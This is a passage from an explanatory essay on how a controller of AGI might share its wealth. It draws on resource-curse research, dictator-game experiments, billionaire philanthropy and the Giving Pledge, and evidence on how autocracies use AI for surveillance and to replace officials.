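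Ross's study mostly compared countries with one another, which makes it hard to rule out other causes, since Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, instead followed individual countries over time, some from the nineteenth century. It found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, when it was already a major oil exporter. Menaldo later argued in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that weak government comes before dependence on oil, and that rulers fall back on oil when they cannot build a tax system or attract other industries.

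Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's data. They found that oil has made a transition to democracy less likely since about 1980, though not before. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned much of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry, and their revenues rose sharply. An average over two centuries hides the later effect, because for most of that time rulers did not receive most of the money.

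Kevin Tsui, in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), studied the size of oil discoveries, which depends more on geology than on politics. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years. However, companies choose where to drill, and the estimate depends heavily on the few countries that have made discoveries on that scale.

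The evidence since 1980 supports a narrower version of the resource curse, in which oil helps existing autocrats stay in power but seldom destroys an established democracy. Consistent with this, Hodler and Raschky found that oil income increased favouritism towards leaders' home regions in countries with weak institutions, but not in those with better ones.

Andersen and Ross's explanation is also relevant to AI, because companies now receive most of the income from it, as they once did from oil. If the parallel holds, the danger that governments pose to democracy would grow when they took over AI companies or came to depend on taxing them. Existing autocracies would be most at risk.

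### Four oil producers

Governments with oil have shared it very differently. The figures below, rounded from World Bank and US government statistics for the early 2020s, show output per person at market exchange rates and the number of babies in every 1,000 who die before their first birthday.

| Producer | Output per person | Infant deaths per 1,000 births | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
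| Norway | $90,000 | 2 | The whole population, including future generations |
| Alaska | $90,000 | 7 | Residents, through cash payments and low taxes |
| Qatar | $75,000 | 5 | Citizens, who are about a tenth of the population |
| Equatorial Guinea | $7,000 | 55 | The president's family and its allies |

When Norway found its first big oilfield in 1969, it had been a parliamentary democracy for decades and had honest officials and strong trade unions. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent. The state saves its oil income in a fund and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value each year. By 2025 the fund held about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for every Norwegian.

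Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its oil fund to nearly every resident since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, faced a budget crisis and cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend had to compete for money with other public programmes. The payment in 2025 was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. The dividend lost most of its value even though Alaskans had elections and courts, partly because politicians preferred cutting it to bringing back an income tax.

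In Qatar, an absolute monarchy, citizens pay no income tax and receive free health care, free education and well-paid government jobs. Most of the country's workers are migrants. Their minimum wage is 1,000 riyals a month, or about $3,300 a year, plus food and lodging. This is more than many could earn at home, but it is about 4 per cent of Qatar's output per person. Until 2020 most of them needed their employer's permission to change jobs. The infant mortality figure leaves most of these workers out, because they are not allowed to bring their families.

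People's share of Qatar's wealth thus has little to do with how much the economy needs their work. Migrants build the stadiums and run the gas plants, but they have little leverage because the government can deport them and employers can easily replace them. Citizens have a claim because they are citizens. They may also have some leverage, since the government raised pay by 60 per cent for citizens in civilian state jobs and by 120 per cent for army officers during the Arab uprisings in 2011.

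Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since he overthrew his uncle in 1979. When oil income peaked around 2008, output was nearly $20,000 per person, yet more than one child in ten died before the age of five. If basic health care costs $100 per person a year, Obiang could have provided it for half of 1 per cent of output. Babies there are still no more likely to survive than babies in neighbouring Cameroon, where output per person is about a quarter as high. Obiang's son, now the vice-president, gave up $30 million of property in a settlement with the US government in 2014, and a French court convicted him of embezzlement in 2017.

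### What explains the differences

Norway and Alaska shared their oil wealth much more widely than Equatorial Guinea did, and the best explanation is that their voters, courts and parties were in place before the money arrived. But these institutions cannot explain why Qatar's citizens live so much better than Equatorial Guinea's, because neither country's ruler has to win a free election.

The number of citizens explains part of that gap. Qatar has about 330,000 citizens and produces about $650,000 for each of them. A ruler who gave citizens a tenth of output could pay each one $65,000 a year, while the same share in Equatorial Guinea at its peak would have been $2,000. That would still have paid for good clinics and schools, but Obiang neglected his people even though there were fewer than two million of them. A small population lowers the total cost of providing for everyone, but it doesn't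 ensure that a ruler will do so.

The remaining explanations are the ruler's motive and the people the ruler has to satisfy. Qatar's royal family has long-standing ties to the country's other leading families, and may feel some duty towards them as well as some fear. Obiang took over a country that his uncle had terrorised, where few organised groups were left to make demands. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of greed from that of the absence of pressure, but they suggest that motive matters most where institutions are weak. Jones and Olken found that the choice of ruler also matters most under those conditions.

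Income from AGI would resemble oil income in needing few workers, but a ruler with oil still depends on other people in ways that a controller of AGI might not. The ruler needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, and has to sell the oil to foreigners, whose courts can confiscate property the ruler owns in their countries, such as a mansion. Even Qatar needs migrant workers. If AI did the migrants' work too, they would lose their wages. Most of the world's people could then be in the same position, because the controller would not need their labour and they would have no claim on the income as citizens.

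One advantage of AGI income over oil income is that there could be much more of it. Oil runs out, and every new citizen reduces the others' share, so Qatar has a reason to keep the number of citizens small. World output of $10,000 trillion, the figure used in the allocation model, would come to $1.25 million per person, nearly twice what Qatar produces per citizen. A controller could then afford to treat everyone on Earth as well as Qatar treats its citizens, but would have to be willing to include everyone.

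## Experiments on power and generosity, and the giving records of the very rich

Economists study this kind of willingness with the dictator game, the simplest laboratory version of someone who controls AGI deciding how much of its benefits to share. An experimenter gives one player money, perhaps $10, and the player decides how much to give a stranger. The stranger cannot refuse the division, bargain or retaliate, so a purely selfish player keeps everything.

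In *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011), Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred papers and found that players gave away 28 per cent of the money on average. Thirty-six per cent of players gave nothing, 17 per cent split the money equally and 5 per cent gave it all away.

Small changes to the rules can make players much less generous. One such change is letting them take money as well as give it, as a controller of AGI could. In a 2007 experiment by the economist John List, 71 per cent of players gave something when they could give but not take. Only 10 per cent did when they could also take up to $5 of the stranger's own money. Engel's analysis had found no significant effect from the option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann rechecked it in 2014 and found that the option clearly reduces giving, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications.

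How players got the money also matters. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren, 2002), some players earned it by answering exam questions. At least 70 per cent of these players gave nothing, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of those who simply received the money. When the experimenters also could not tell who had given what, at least 95 per cent of the earners gave nothing. Someone who had spent years building AGI would probably feel they had earned the proceeds, and might not have to care whether anyone saw how much they gave.

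These results suggest that a controller would give less than 28 per cent. But $10 is useful to a student, while a controller would already have more than they could spend on themselves.

### Elite students and millionaires

Most players in dictator games are students with no particular prospect of power. Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits (2015), in *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite*, tested 208 students at Yale Law School, many of whose graduates go on to run American institutions. They varied how much the other person gained from each dollar a player gave up, which shows whether a player cares more about equality or about the total the two receive.

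Suppose a player has $100, and each dollar given up becomes $4 for the other person. A player who wants equal payments gives up $20, so that both end with $80. If each dollar given up becomes only 25 cents, the same player gives up $80, and both end with $20. A player who cares more about the total, which economists call efficiency, gives up more when each dollar becomes more for the other person.

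Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans* reports that 79.8 per cent of the Yale students favoured efficiency over equality, compared with 49.8 per cent of ordinary Americans. Undergraduates at Berkeley, another selective university, fell in between, favouring efficiency by about 3 to 2, according to Boston University. The Yale students were also more selfish than the general population. Yet they were Democrats by more than 10 to 1, according to Fisman and Markovits, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Democratic elites don't seem to care much about equality (sentences to ponder)* (2015). People's stated views on equality may therefore be a poor guide to how they would use control of AGI.

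A controller who favoured efficiency could still be generous, because efficiency-minded people give most when giving is cheap, and AGI could make it very cheap to provide someone with a comfortable life. But such a controller would accept large inequalities if sharing equally meant producing less.

These preferences can also change. Yale assigns new law students to their first-term teachers at random, which Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009) used as a natural experiment in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*. Students whose teachers stressed traditional economics cared more about efficiency than students whose teachers drew on the humanities. If one term with a teacher can shift preferences, years with an AI adviser could shift them much more.

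*Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy, 2015) reports an experiment with people in the Netherlands who had at least €1 million in the bank. In a dictator game with a person on a low income, the millionaires gave an average of €71 out of €100, more than players in any earlier study. They gave less, about €64, when the other person could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. So the millionaires were more generous when the other person had no power over them, the reverse of what the political models predict for a selfish ruler.

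This result is encouraging, but the stakes were tiny. To someone with €1 million, €71 is like 7 cents to someone with €1,000. The experiment shows that many rich people will give a poor person a little money without pressure, but not that they would give away 71 per cent of a fortune.

### Whether more power leads to more abuse

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave Swiss business students real power over one another's pay. In the first of two experiments, 162 students became leaders. Each could keep a standard division, which paid the leader slightly more than a follower, or accept slightly less so that followers got more. A leader could also take an extra 50 points, which reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and took 180 from the followers.

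| Followers | Options | Estimated chance that a leader harmed the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% |

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, 97 per cent of the students said a responsible leader would not choose the harmful option. Then 168 of them led for 15 rounds. Of these leaders, 72 received two more followers after five rounds and the fourth option after ten. Among leaders who had personally rejected the harmful option beforehand, 47 per cent of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power.

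A personality test for honesty predicted how leaders behaved at the start, but honest leaders were no better protected against the effect of extra power. This weakens the case for Althaus and Baumann's proposal to screen candidates for powerful positions. A test might keep out the worst people and still fail to predict how the rest would behave once they had far more power.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that power corrupts people over time. Leaders with little power behaved about as well in the last five rounds as in the first five. The others behaved worse after their power grew, so how much power leaders had seems to have mattered more than how long they had held it. Fifteen rounds in a laboratory is a very short time to hold power, but Jones and Olken also found no sign that national leaders became worse for economic growth the longer they ruled.

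Greater temptation could explain some of the result without any change in character, since the fourth option tripled what a leader could gain. Leaders may also have felt that they were hurting nobody very much, because for the same 50-point gain, each of three followers lost 20 points, whereas a single follower lost 60. Both explanations would apply even more strongly to AGI. Someone who took a dollar from every person on Earth would gain about $8 billion, and each person would lose too little to trouble the taker's conscience.

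Power's effect was also more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) describes later research that linked high testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. Results like these need larger samples before anyone relies on them, but they fit the common observation that some people handle power better than others.

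### Whether wealth makes people less ethical

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012), a well-known paper, reported seven studies that seemed to show that rich people behave worse than poor people. In two of them, observers in California judged drivers' social class by their cars and found that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other vehicles and pedestrians. In another, people led to feel high in status took an average of 1.17 sweets from a jar meant for children, compared with 0.60 for people led to feel low in status.

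The evidence was weaker than the number of studies, seven, suggested. The pedestrian study covered 152 cars, but only five were in the lowest of its five status groups and 13 in the highest. Several results barely reached statistical significance.

In *Social status and unethical behavior*, Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023) repeated both driving studies with enough observations to detect an effect of the original size. They published their plans in advance so that they could not pick a favourable analysis, and found no evidence that higher-status drivers behaved worse. FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* lists three attempts to replicate parts of the original paper; two failed and one had mixed results.

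A much larger body of evidence points slightly the other way. *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025) summarises an analysis of 471 studies with 2.34 million participants. People from higher social classes were a little more helpful and generous, especially when helping was costly, perhaps because they could better afford it. But they were more generous only when other people could see them, a tentative finding because few studies examined this difference. If it is right, some of the generosity of the rich depends on wanting a good reputation, and someone who controlled AGI and no longer needed anyone's good opinion might give less.

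Hardly any of these participants were billionaires, so the research cannot show how an enormous fortune affects a person. It does suggest that class is a poor predictor of character within the normal range of wealth, and that being rich is not enough reason to assume someone who controls AGI would be cruel.

### What the richest Americans have given away

The giving records of the very rich avoid the experiments' problem of small stakes. Forbes estimates how much each of the 400 richest Americans has given to charity, counting only money that charities have received. By 2025 they had given $319 billion over their lifetimes, or 4.6 per cent of their wealth, down from 5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Forbes article republished by Graphic Online. Three-quarters had given less than 5 per cent, and 40 per cent had given less than 1 per cent. On the 2024 list, about a third had given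 less than 1 per cent and only ten people had given 20 per cent or more, according to ThinkAdvisor's *10 Most Generous American Billionaires* (2024).

Some people give far more. George Soros has given away 76 per cent of his wealth, according to Fortune (2026), without signing the Giving Pledge, the best-known public promise to give away wealth. MacKenzie Scott, who received a large block of Amazon shares when she divorced Jeff Bezos, has given away more than $26 billion since 2019. Fortune reports that she is still worth nearly $37 billion because the shares she kept have risen so much.

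Rising share prices have made it hard for even generous donors to give money away as fast as their wealth grows. The 25 biggest American donors gave $34 billion in 2025, but their lifetime giving came to 14 per cent of their wealth, the lowest figure since 2021, according to The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers*. If AGI made its owners' wealth grow much faster than today's shares do, they could give record amounts each year and still be giving a smaller and smaller proportion of their wealth.

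Forbes's figures may make the rich look less generous than they are. Most of these people are still alive and could give much more later. The figures also leave out money that donors have put into foundations but that hasn't yet reached a charity. Elon Musk gave about $5.7 billion of Tesla shares to charity in 2021, mostly to his own foundation, and little of it appears in Forbes's count. Some billionaires believe their companies do more good than their donations would. That could be true of a company that makes cheap medicine, but people with no income could not buy the medicine.

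A ranking of the richest people also tends to exclude those who gave the most. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away his whole $8 billion fortune and dropped off the list. Competition to control AGI could have a similar effect. A founder who gave away most of their shares early would have fewer votes in the company when AGI arrived, so founders who kept their shares would be more likely to be in control.

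### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or when they die. The promise is not legally binding, and the organisers do not track whether anyone keeps it.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) examines the wealth of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the pledge in 2010. Its researchers work for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on great wealth, but they published their data. Of the 57 signatories, 32 were still billionaires in 2025. Together they were worth $908 billion, 283 per cent more than in 2010, or 166 per cent more after inflation.

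Their wealth had therefore grown by about $670 billion. The 57 original signers, including those who had since died, had together given away about $206 billion, less than a third of that growth. The 32 billionaires' fortunes rose by an average of more than 9 per cent a year even after their gifts, so they would have had to give away roughly another 9 per cent every year to stop getting richer.

Only one living couple among the original signers, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half their wealth. Collins and colleagues report that they had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, which means they had given away 62 per cent. Forbes puts the share at 44 per cent, according to the newsletter Build with Bracket. Collins and colleagues count money as soon as it enters a foundation, while Forbes counts it only once a charity receives it.

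Living signers can still keep their promise in their wills, so those who have died are a better test. Of the 22 American signers who had died by 2025, eight had given away at least half their wealth, though some of the other estates were still being settled. That is a low figure for people who volunteered to make the promise in public, and only about 13 per cent of American billionaires have signed. Some signers may never have been very committed. Melinda French Gates has acknowledged that some people join "because it looks good", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

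About 80 per cent of the original signers' gifts went to private foundations. In 2023 the foundations of the living signers paid out a median of 9.2 per cent of their assets, well above the 5 per cent that American law generally requires, so most were not just hoarding the money. But a donor who runs a foundation still decides who benefits. Someone who controlled AGI could likewise give away huge sums while letting nobody else choose how to use them.

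Enthusiasm for the pledge seems to have weakened. Four people signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Fortune, even though the number of billionaires keeps growing. The investor Peter Thiel has encouraged signers to withdraw, and says he urged Musk to do so because Gates would choose "left-wing nonprofits" to receive the money. Even very generous donors can change their minds about who should benefit. In June 2026 Fortune reported that Buffett was breaking from a "lifetime" pledge to the Gates Foundation. Several founders of AI companies have also made promises, but most of these promises are too recent to have much of a record.

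### Average generosity and the luck of the draw

When many people give, the average matters most, because generous people make up for selfish ones. With a single controller, the average could be misleading. If the controller behaved like a random player in Engel's dictator games, there would be a 36 per cent chance that everyone else got nothing. If five such people each controlled a fifth of the world's income, the chance that all five gave nothing would be 0.36^5, or about 0.6 per cent, although the average gift would be the same.

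Real billionaires differ more in generosity than in wealth. The table below uses Forbes's figures for the ten richest Americans in May 2026, as reported in ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World's Least Charitable to the Public* (2026). The last column follows the allocation model and shows how much each person other than the controller would receive per year if the controller had $10,000 trillion a year and gave away the same share as the billionaire in that row.

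| Person | Wealth | Lifetime giving | Share given | Others would receive, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | $270 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.03% | About $400 |
| Elon Musk | $780 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.06% | About $800 |
| Jensen Huang | $162 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.11% | About $1,400 |
| Larry Ellison | $241 billion | $1.0 billion | 0.41% | About $5,000 |
| Jeff Bezos | $250 billion | $4.7 billion | 1.85% | About $23,000 |
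| Sergey Brin | $249 billion | $5.1 billion | 2.01% | About $25,000 |
| Michael Dell | $139 billion | $3.3 billion | 2.32% | About $29,000 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $213 billion | $6.1 billion | 2.78% | About $35,000 |
| Steve Ballmer | $141 billion | $6.5 billion | 4.41% | About $55,000 |
| Warren Buffett | $146 billion | $68.3 billion | 31.87% | About $400,000 |

The last column is not a prediction about these ten people. Giving away shares today can mean losing control of a company, and a person with the whole world's income might find it much easier to be generous. A sole controller would also know that nobody else could help the poor, while today's billionaires know that governments and other donors will help if they do not.

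The most generous of the ten has given about a thousand times as large a share as the least generous, and a stranger could not have guessed from their wealth which was which. Four of the ten have given less than 1 per cent, the share that would be enough for a controller of AGI to provide everyone with $12,500 a year. In a world that rich, the difference between a controller giving 5 and 30 per cent would matter much less to most people than the difference between giving almost nothing and 1 per cent.

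If the ten shared control equally and each gave away the same fraction as in the table, everyone else would receive about $57,000 a year, about 70 per cent of it from Buffett. Nobody would have to identify the generous one beforehand. But each would need secure control of a tenth of the income, so that the other nine could not block that person's gift or take the money.

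## What autocracies' use of AI shows so far

The generosity of whoever controls AGI would matter much less if they still needed other people. Autocrats have reason to want to do without them, and several governments already use AI to watch citizens and officials, or to do some of the officials' work. AI has made these rulers better at finding opponents, but they still rely on people to run the systems and use force.

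### Loyal or competent

A dictator needs generals, police officers, censors and clerks, and the most capable are often the most dangerous. A popular general who wins wars, for example, is well placed to stage a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to choose subordinates for loyalty rather than talent, and they govern worse as a result. Political scientists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that such regimes prefer "crackpots and fools" whose mediocrity keeps them loyal.

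Suppose an able minister would bring a ruler 10 more units of revenue a year than a mediocre one, but would raise the yearly chance of a coup by 4 percentage points. If staying in power is worth 500 units to the ruler, the extra risk is an expected loss of 20 units a year, so the ruler appoints the mediocre minister. If close monitoring cut the extra risk to 1 percentage point, the expected loss would fall to 5 units, and the ruler would appoint the able one. An AI that did the job as well as the able minister and could not plot would bring in the extra 10 units without raising the risk of a coup.

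Ending the trade-off could help or harm the population. Mao's officials made China's famine worse by reporting harvests that did not exist, and a more competent state would make fewer such mistakes. But able subordinates sometimes stop bad policies or remove bad rulers.

### Watching the officials

Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2026 that AI could help an autocrat escape the trade-off, either by monitoring subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

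Rulers have usually monitored officials through informants, who have interests of their own. China tried using AI instead, with a system called Zero Trust that the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. In *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, Chen (2019) reported that the system compared records from more than 150 government databases and mapped officials' families and friends. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in savings or a relative's bid for a government contract. If the estimated chance of corruption passed a set level, the system alerted the authorities, who checked the case themselves. It had caught 8,721 officials since 2012. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

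Only 30 counties and cities used Zero Trust, about 1 per cent of China's administrative area. The organisers chose poor places far from the centres of power to avoid provoking powerful officials. Even there, officials were reluctant to hand over data, and some questioned whether the system could legally access it. By 2019 several local governments had switched the system off, and its researchers saw little hope of using it nationwide. Gunitsky thinks the system probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate.

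A ruler may therefore need officials' cooperation to install a system that monitors them, and the officials strong enough to threaten the ruler may also be strong enough to keep it out of their offices. But Zero Trust was only a pilot, and China's leaders have not given up on using AI to monitor officials. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes 2026 guidelines from eight national agencies that call for using AI to look for collusion over public contracts. In Zhejiang province, investigators had already detained an official in January 2025 after AI flagged several suspicious tenders, and a court later sentenced the official to two and a half years.

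In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) expects illiberal leaders to use AI surveillance to find and punish disloyal officials on a large scale. Officials can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. If AI removed that privacy, citizens would lose some protection against those abuses, even if AI replaced no officials.

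### Replacing the officials

Some governments want to use AI to do the work of state employees, as well as for monitoring. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that they need no salary and cannot be arrested. Such presenters also could not protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she interrupted the news on Russian television with an anti-war sign soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

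These are plans rather than results, and Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that they would free a ruler from unreliable subordinates. AI systems need engineers to maintain and retrain them, and a ruler cannot judge whether they do this honestly. The engineers could hide a threat, delay a warning or change whom the police arrest, all unnoticed. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes helped to replace them. In the example of the minister, using AI would be worth it only if the engineers raised the yearly chance of a coup by less than 2 percentage points.

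The Russian government already treats its engineers as essential. When IT specialists began leaving the country in 2022, the government let them defer military service, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their companies from taxes. A few engineers can run an AI system, but the government could not know in advance which ones it would need, so it tried to keep them all.

Most autocracies also depend on foreigners for leading AI because they cannot build it themselves. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre that the UAE is building in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut the models off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler who had replaced half the civil service with one of these models could have suddenly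 lost access to it.

Foreign help also has advantages for a ruler. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a battalion of foreign soldiers to put down internal revolts, since foreigners have few local allies to plot with. A foreign AI company might be just as unlikely to join a local coup, but it would have to obey its own government.

This dependence does little for ordinary people, as selectorate theory predicts. Russia, for example, tried to keep its engineers by giving them cheap mortgages and exemptions from military service, rather than by improving public services such as hospitals.

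### Facial recognition and protest in China

AI could do much of the work of watching a whole population, which used to take many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or roughly one staff member or informant for every 60 people, according to *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026).

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured how much facial recognition helps an autocracy. They matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of about 3 million government contracts. In the three months after unrest, local police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras.

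It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Places that expect unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make AI seem to cause protests. To avoid this bias, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which police purchases do not affect. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, some kinds of weather made local unrest more likely. If AI helps to suppress unrest, the same weather should lead to less unrest where the police have more AI.

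A stock of police AI one standard deviation above average reduced the effect on unrest of weather that favors protest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and cameras reduced it by about half. If such weather would normally lead to eight extra incidents, there would be about six with the additional AI and four with the additional AI and cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, so the result does not seem to arise just because places with more modern governments are calmer. However, the estimate of a quarter is imprecise and only borderline significant in the simplest version of the analysis.

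Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. AI seems to have replaced some of the people an autocracy uses to control its citizens. But the police still needed skilled staff to analyse what the AI found. This fits Gunitsky and Schneier's argument that rulers exchange one kind of dependence for another.

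The companies also gained. Two years after winning their first police contract from a place with recent unrest, they had produced about ten more software products, or 49 per cent more, than they otherwise would have. Some of the extra products were for ordinary businesses, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other AI companies suffered.

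Repression and innovation can thus support each other, contrary to the common view that autocracy stifles new technology. This makes it more plausible that an autocracy could overtake the democracies in AI, which is one of nonplus's two largest routes to control by a small group. But the new products were mostly small advances, and success in facial recognition, where police data is especially useful, may not carry over to AGI. Beraja and colleagues also do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

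### Where surveillance fails

AI is good at recognising people the police are already looking for. Russia's main federal investigators now use it to search terabytes of video and have identified hundreds of suspects, according to their chief, quoted in The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. In China's Xinjiang region, the authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* cites this as surveillance that works as its operators intended.

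Picking out unknown opponents is much harder. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, it will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must ignore most of the alerts or harass thousands of people who have done nothing. They could make the system less sensitive, but then it would miss more real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and think better AI can never remove it.

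Some errors will always remain, but better AI could make them much less of a problem. Suppose the police checked everyone the system had flagged twice more, with 99 per cent accuracy each time. If the errors were independent, the 10,000 innocent people on the list would fall to 100 and then to about one, while nearly all the real opponents would remain. Today each check takes an investigator's time, but AGI could do it with little human work. The errors would not be fully independent, though, because every check might rely on the same misleading data.

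Bad data may be the more lasting problem. People who fear the government hide their opinions, so an AI can learn less from what they write. A paper on this "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), tested the idea with data on Chinese censorship. The AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people began to reveal their real opinions. More data did not easily solve the problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that local officials change their figures to please their superiors, and that citizens learn which words and movements attract attention.

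China's pandemic health codes show how local officials can also misuse such a system. The codes gave each person a green, yellow or red status that determined where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest over their savings. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against pandemic restrictions, and on 7 December the government dropped many of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the episode as a failure of automated control, but it is weak evidence for the calibration dilemma in particular, because people were protesting against three years of lockdowns as much as against mistaken codes, and the economy was also under strain.

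Iran provides clearer evidence that rulers still need people to enforce their rule. After the protests that began in 2022, its government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the hijab rules, but many women kept breaking them. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces. The government survived by shooting protesters and bringing in foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that identifying opponents is not enough to stop them, because the people who use force can shirk, change sides or disobey.

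A government's need for human enforcers protects the population only if many of those enforcers would refuse a terrible order. In Iran, enough of them obeyed. A government can also make obedience more likely by hiring foreigners as enforcers.

### Help for rulers and for their opponents

AI-assisted repression has spread beyond a few countries. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. AI lets security forces search messages, bank records and location data far faster than people could by hand, and the falling cost of running it has made this affordable for poorer governments. Feldstein and Joshi believe AI explains much of the rise, though the score also covers older methods such as internet shutdowns. Voelsen and Schade (2026), in *KI als Risiko für die Demokratie*, a paper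 from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, also warn that AI could promote digital authoritarianism.

Feldstein and Joshi also find that the new technologies help activists. In Hungary, opponents of an increasingly autocratic government exposed corruption and reached voters outside the state-controlled media, which helped them defeat a powerful incumbent. Young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media to organise, and forced their leaders from office.

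These successes owe more to phones and social media than to AI. They also relied on votes and mass protest, so they show that technology can help people use leverage they already have. If a ruler could ignore an election and use robots against a crowd, an activist with a good AI system might be able to expose every theft but not prevent it.

### What stronger AI could change

All this evidence comes from AI much weaker than AGI, and the study of Chinese police is mostly about facial recognition bought before 2020. Autocrats' failure to replace officials with AI so far therefore does not show that they will never be able to. Forethought's coup scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts. Gunitsky limits his claim that AI will need human engineers to "the foreseeable future", and mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him it would soon run without them.

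More capable AI would weaken some present limits more than others. AGI could by definition do the engineers' work, and robots as capable as people could do the soldiers' work. But dependence on foreign suppliers could get worse. If a ruler automated the whole state with AGI rented from an American company, that company or the US government might have the real control.

How rulers treat the people they now need is a better sign of how far autocracies' use of AI has gone than announcements and purchases are. Those are poor signs because governments like to seem modern and companies exaggerate what they sell.

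| People rulers rely on now | Early sign that AI is ending the dependence |
|---|---|
| Officials | A government dismisses much of its staff and keeps its services running |
| Engineers | State AI systems run and improve with hardly any staff, and engineers lose their special privileges |
| Soldiers and police | Machines break up large protests, and only a few people could refuse the order |
| Foreign AI companies | An autocracy runs leading models on chips and data centres that no other country can cut off |
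| The public | A government responds to unrest with less public spending where its police have more AI |

The UAE's plan will test by 2028 whether AI can reduce a government's dependence on civil servants. If officials stay on to check the AI's work, as China's inspectors did with Zero Trust, the civil service will be faster but the government will still depend on the people in it.

Researchers could look for the last sign in the table now, since Beraja and colleagues have matched unrest to police purchases across China. If local governments with more police AI now spend less on public services after a protest than they used to, and those with little police AI have not cut back, rulers may already be sharing less because they have less to fear.

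## What AI companies and governments have promised and done

Most autocrats who want the best AI have to rent it from American companies. The leaders of these companies have often said that nobody should control AGI alone, and they have also promised to share the profits. Whoever controlled AGI could lose interest in keeping these promises, which would then protect other people only if somebody else could enforce them.

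### Who can direct the leading systems

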